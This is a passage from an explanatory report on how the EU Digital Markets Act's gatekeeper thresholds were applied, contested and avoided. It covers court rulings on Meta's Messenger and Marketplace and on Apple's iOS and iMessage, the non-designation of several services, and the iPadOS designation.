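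Meta pointed out that at least 80% of Messenger's monthly users also used Facebook's other features. The court replied that Meta had chosen to require a Facebook login. By Meta's own figures, at most 30% of Messenger's daily users came to it from Facebook in their first phone session of the day.

Meta also argued that Facebook and Messenger had the same purpose, letting people communicate and share things. This didn't help, because a shared purpose can make two products count as one service only if they belong to the same category, as two browsers do. Facebook is a social network and Messenger is a messaging service, which are different categories.

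The two sides also disagreed about how to count Messenger's users. Meta wanted to count only people who used Messenger separately from Facebook. Under the annex, anyone who takes part in at least one conversation on a messaging service in a month is an active user of it. One person can be a user of several services, so somebody who reads Facebook and sends one message on Messenger counts as a user of both. Splitting products into different categories can bring more services under the rules, because the company can't divide the overlapping users between them.

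Meta warned that treating Messenger as a separate service would discourage companies from turning a feature into its own product. The court answered that innovation isn't one of the criteria for designation, but Meta was probably right about the incentive. The Commission did not separate the chat functions of TikTok and LinkedIn, which lacked the features that set Messenger apart, such as a dedicated app. LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) reports that the Commission also treated Booking.com as one service, although it sells hotel stays, flights and car rental. When Meta cited this decision, the court noted that Booking's customers could reach everything without a separate app. A company that wants its chat function to count as part of its social network therefore has a reason to keep it inside the main app.

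### What Apple could not challenge

Apple also used its case to challenge the duty to make iOS work with other companies' products. The General Court refused to consider this challenge because the designation decision applied the Act's test for gatekeepers, and the duty was only a consequence of that decision. Amazon, by contrast, had been able to challenge the Digital Services Act's user threshold because the Commission had applied that threshold in its decision. Apple can still challenge the duty later if the Commission adopts a decision specifying how Apple must comply.

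Apple also objected to the Commission classifying iMessage as a messaging service under the Act, even though the Commission had decided not to designate it. The court held that Apple couldn't challenge this classification because it imposed no duties, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) explains. Apple lost every part of its case and had until about mid-September 2026 to appeal on points of law. The deadline to appeal the Meta judgment was about mid-August.

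### Article 13 and deliberate splitting

The purpose test covers products that a company has always run separately as well as ones it has just divided. Article 13 forbids a company to split a service "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to circumvent the thresholds. If a company does so anyway, the Commission can still designate it.

To use this rule, the Commission would have to show that the company split a service, that the undivided service would meet the thresholds, and that the company split it to get below them. The last point is likely to be the hardest to prove, because a company can nearly always give a commercial reason for having two products. Internal documents would be the best evidence. Without them, the Commission might rely on the timing of the split or on the lack of any plausible benefit to customers.

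Apple's operating systems show how hard it is to decide what counts as one service. Apple used one system for iPhones and iPads until 2019, when it introduced iPadOS. The EU didn't adopt the Digital Markets Act until 2022, so it would be hard to argue that Apple split the system to avoid the Act's thresholds.

The Commission's decision on Safari and the App Store mentioned Article 13 but relied on the purpose test, which doesn't require proof of motive. Article 13 would matter more if a company redesigned its products to have different purposes. Suppose a company splits a messaging app with 50 million users into two, one for work and one for families, with 30 million users each. The purpose test might then treat them as separate services, and the Commission would need evidence of why the company split the app.

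### Marketplace's 20 listings

Meta got Facebook Marketplace below the size thresholds by restricting what people could do on it. Marketplace lets people advertise things for sale. Meta said it was for private individuals, while the Commission thought many of the sellers were businesses.

Most of these sellers used personal profiles, so nobody had an exact count of businesses. The Commission instead counted "power sellers", users who had posted at least 28 listings in some month of the year, with at least 80% of them in the same category. By this measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, over ten times the threshold.

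On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited each user to 20 listings a month in the general category for items and five for vehicles, car parts and property. Nobody could post 28 listings in one category after that, so the number of power sellers fell to zero.

The Commission told the court that a furniture dealer who had advertised 28 sofas a month could still advertise 20, or 240 a year, and would no longer count as a business. It added that one listing can offer several items. But its decision included neither argument and said only that such users "could still be considered business users". The decision also described the new limits as future plans, although Meta had told the Commission that they were already in force.

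The General Court therefore annulled the designation of Marketplace. The Commission may look at the previous three years to decide whether a service met the user thresholds, but it has to classify the service as it is at the time of the decision. The Commission also had to explain why Marketplace still served businesses when, by the Commission's own measure, it no longer had any business users. The court didn't decide whether Marketplace had too few business users.

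By then the Commission had already ended Marketplace's designation, on 23 April 2025, because the service had fewer than 10,000 business users. Meta had made further changes to Marketplace in December 2023 and January 2024, and asked the Commission to reconsider on 5 March 2024, according to the Cyprus News Agency. The gatekeeper duties began two days later. RTÉ calls the later court ruling "largely academic", but an annulment removes the designation from the start, which could matter if Meta sought damages for the 13 months in which the duties applied.

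According to the European Commission's report on 2025, this was the first time the Commission had removed a service from a gatekeeper's designation. At the end of that year, the Act covered seven gatekeepers and 23 services.

This was probably avoidance. It wasn't evasion in the strict sense, because Meta told the Commission in its July 2023 notification that the new limits would leave no power sellers on Marketplace. Article 13's ban on splitting also doesn't seem to cover what Meta did, because it restricted one service rather than dividing it.

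It is less clear whether the avoidance defeated the law's purpose. The Act protects businesses that depend on a large platform, and if few businesses use Marketplace, few need protection from it. But the businesses that had sold there lost some or all of their access to its customers, so the threshold may have left them worse off. Meta could give up these sellers more easily than most companies could, since Marketplace was a side feature of Facebook and, by Meta's account, was meant for private sellers anyway.

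### Above the numbers but not designated

Some companies exceeded the thresholds but still persuaded the Commission that a service wasn't an important gateway between businesses and their customers. On 12 February 2024, after five-month investigations, the Commission decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or three Microsoft services: the search engine Bing, the browser Edge and the advertising service Microsoft Advertising.

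iMessage had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Apple didn't dispute that it probably had over 10,000 business users. But many of its users barely used it. In one survey that Apple submitted, 2.5% of people in the EU named iMessage as their main messaging service, compared with 61.3% for WhatsApp and 23% for Messenger.

To check Apple's claims, the European Commission sent questions to 35 messaging companies and 117 businesses that used Apple's tool for messaging customers, according to *Case DMA.100022 Apple* (2024). It found that WhatsApp had more monthly users than iMessage even among owners of Apple devices, and that people on those devices sent several times more messages with WhatsApp or Messenger than with iMessage. It also found that Apple's tool for businesses had an extremely small user base. The Commission disregarded one of Apple's surveys, from Luxembourg, because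 respondents weren't offered iMessage as an answer.

Meta had also argued, unsuccessfully, that Messenger was unimportant to businesses. It claimed that Messenger carried at most 5% of communication between businesses and consumers, but it calculated this with a method from competition law and didn't explain why the method was suitable. It showed that 73% of people used more than one messaging service, but only for Germany in 2021, and it gave no figures on how much time people spent on each service. Messenger also had millions of business users, well above the threshold of 10,000.

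Apple and Meta both said people had alternatives. Apple could show that its users preferred those alternatives on the same phones. ByteDance had given the Commission no comparable data for TikTok.

Edge escaped designation partly because of its small share of web browsing. It had 5.8% of page views in Europe in December 2022, while Google's Chrome had 59%, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5.8% browser usage*. Edge also runs on Blink, a browser engine that Microsoft doesn't fully control. Microsoft installs Edge on every Windows computer, but the Commission found that this hadn't made Edge an important gateway.

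The browser company Opera went to court to get Edge designated, which might have required Microsoft to show Windows users a choice of browsers that included Opera. In September 2026 the General Court dismissed the case and confirmed that low usage was a valid reason not to designate Edge (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, 2026). But it accepted that Opera was entitled to sue, so a company that wins an exemption may have to defend it against competitors.

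The Commission can accept a company's arguments without a long investigation. It accepted them for Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook and Samsung's browser, and in February 2026 it decided not to designate Apple Maps or Apple Ads, Apple's advertising service. The European Commission's *Commission finds Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) lists the low usage of Apple Maps and the very small scale of Apple Ads among the reasons.

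At least nine services have therefore met the thresholds without being designated. In the cases where the Commission's reasons are described above, the service was small compared with its rivals or people used it little. The thresholds are fixed, but a rebuttal seems to depend largely on how the service compares with its rivals. A browser with 50 million users might avoid designation if its main rival had 400 million, but be designated if all its rivals were smaller.

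### Designation below the numbers

The Commission can also designate a company whose service is below the thresholds, if the company meets the three underlying conditions for a gatekeeper. Because the presumption doesn't apply in that case, the Commission has to investigate and show that the conditions are met. Under Article 17, it should try to finish the investigation within 12 months.

The Commission used this power on 29 April 2024 to designate Apple for iPadOS. Apple had succeeded in having iPadOS treated as a separate service from iOS, and only iOS met the thresholds. But the Commission concluded that iPadOS was an important gateway and that its users and app developers were locked in.

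Apple had six months to comply, so the duties for iPadOS began almost eight months after those for iOS. Apple's successful argument that the two were separate operating systems delayed the duties for iPadOS but did not permanently exempt it. The Commission can therefore use its power to designate services below the size thresholds to cover a split product, even when it can't prove that the company split it on purpose.

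In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should be designated gatekeepers for their cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage. It aims to finish such investigations within 12 months, in this case by November 2026. User counts are an awkward measure of a cloud service's importance because most people use one only indirectly. Somebody who watches a film stored on Amazon's computers is a customer of the film service and may not know that Amazon is involved. A cloud service could therefore be essential to thousands of businesses and still have few end users of its own.
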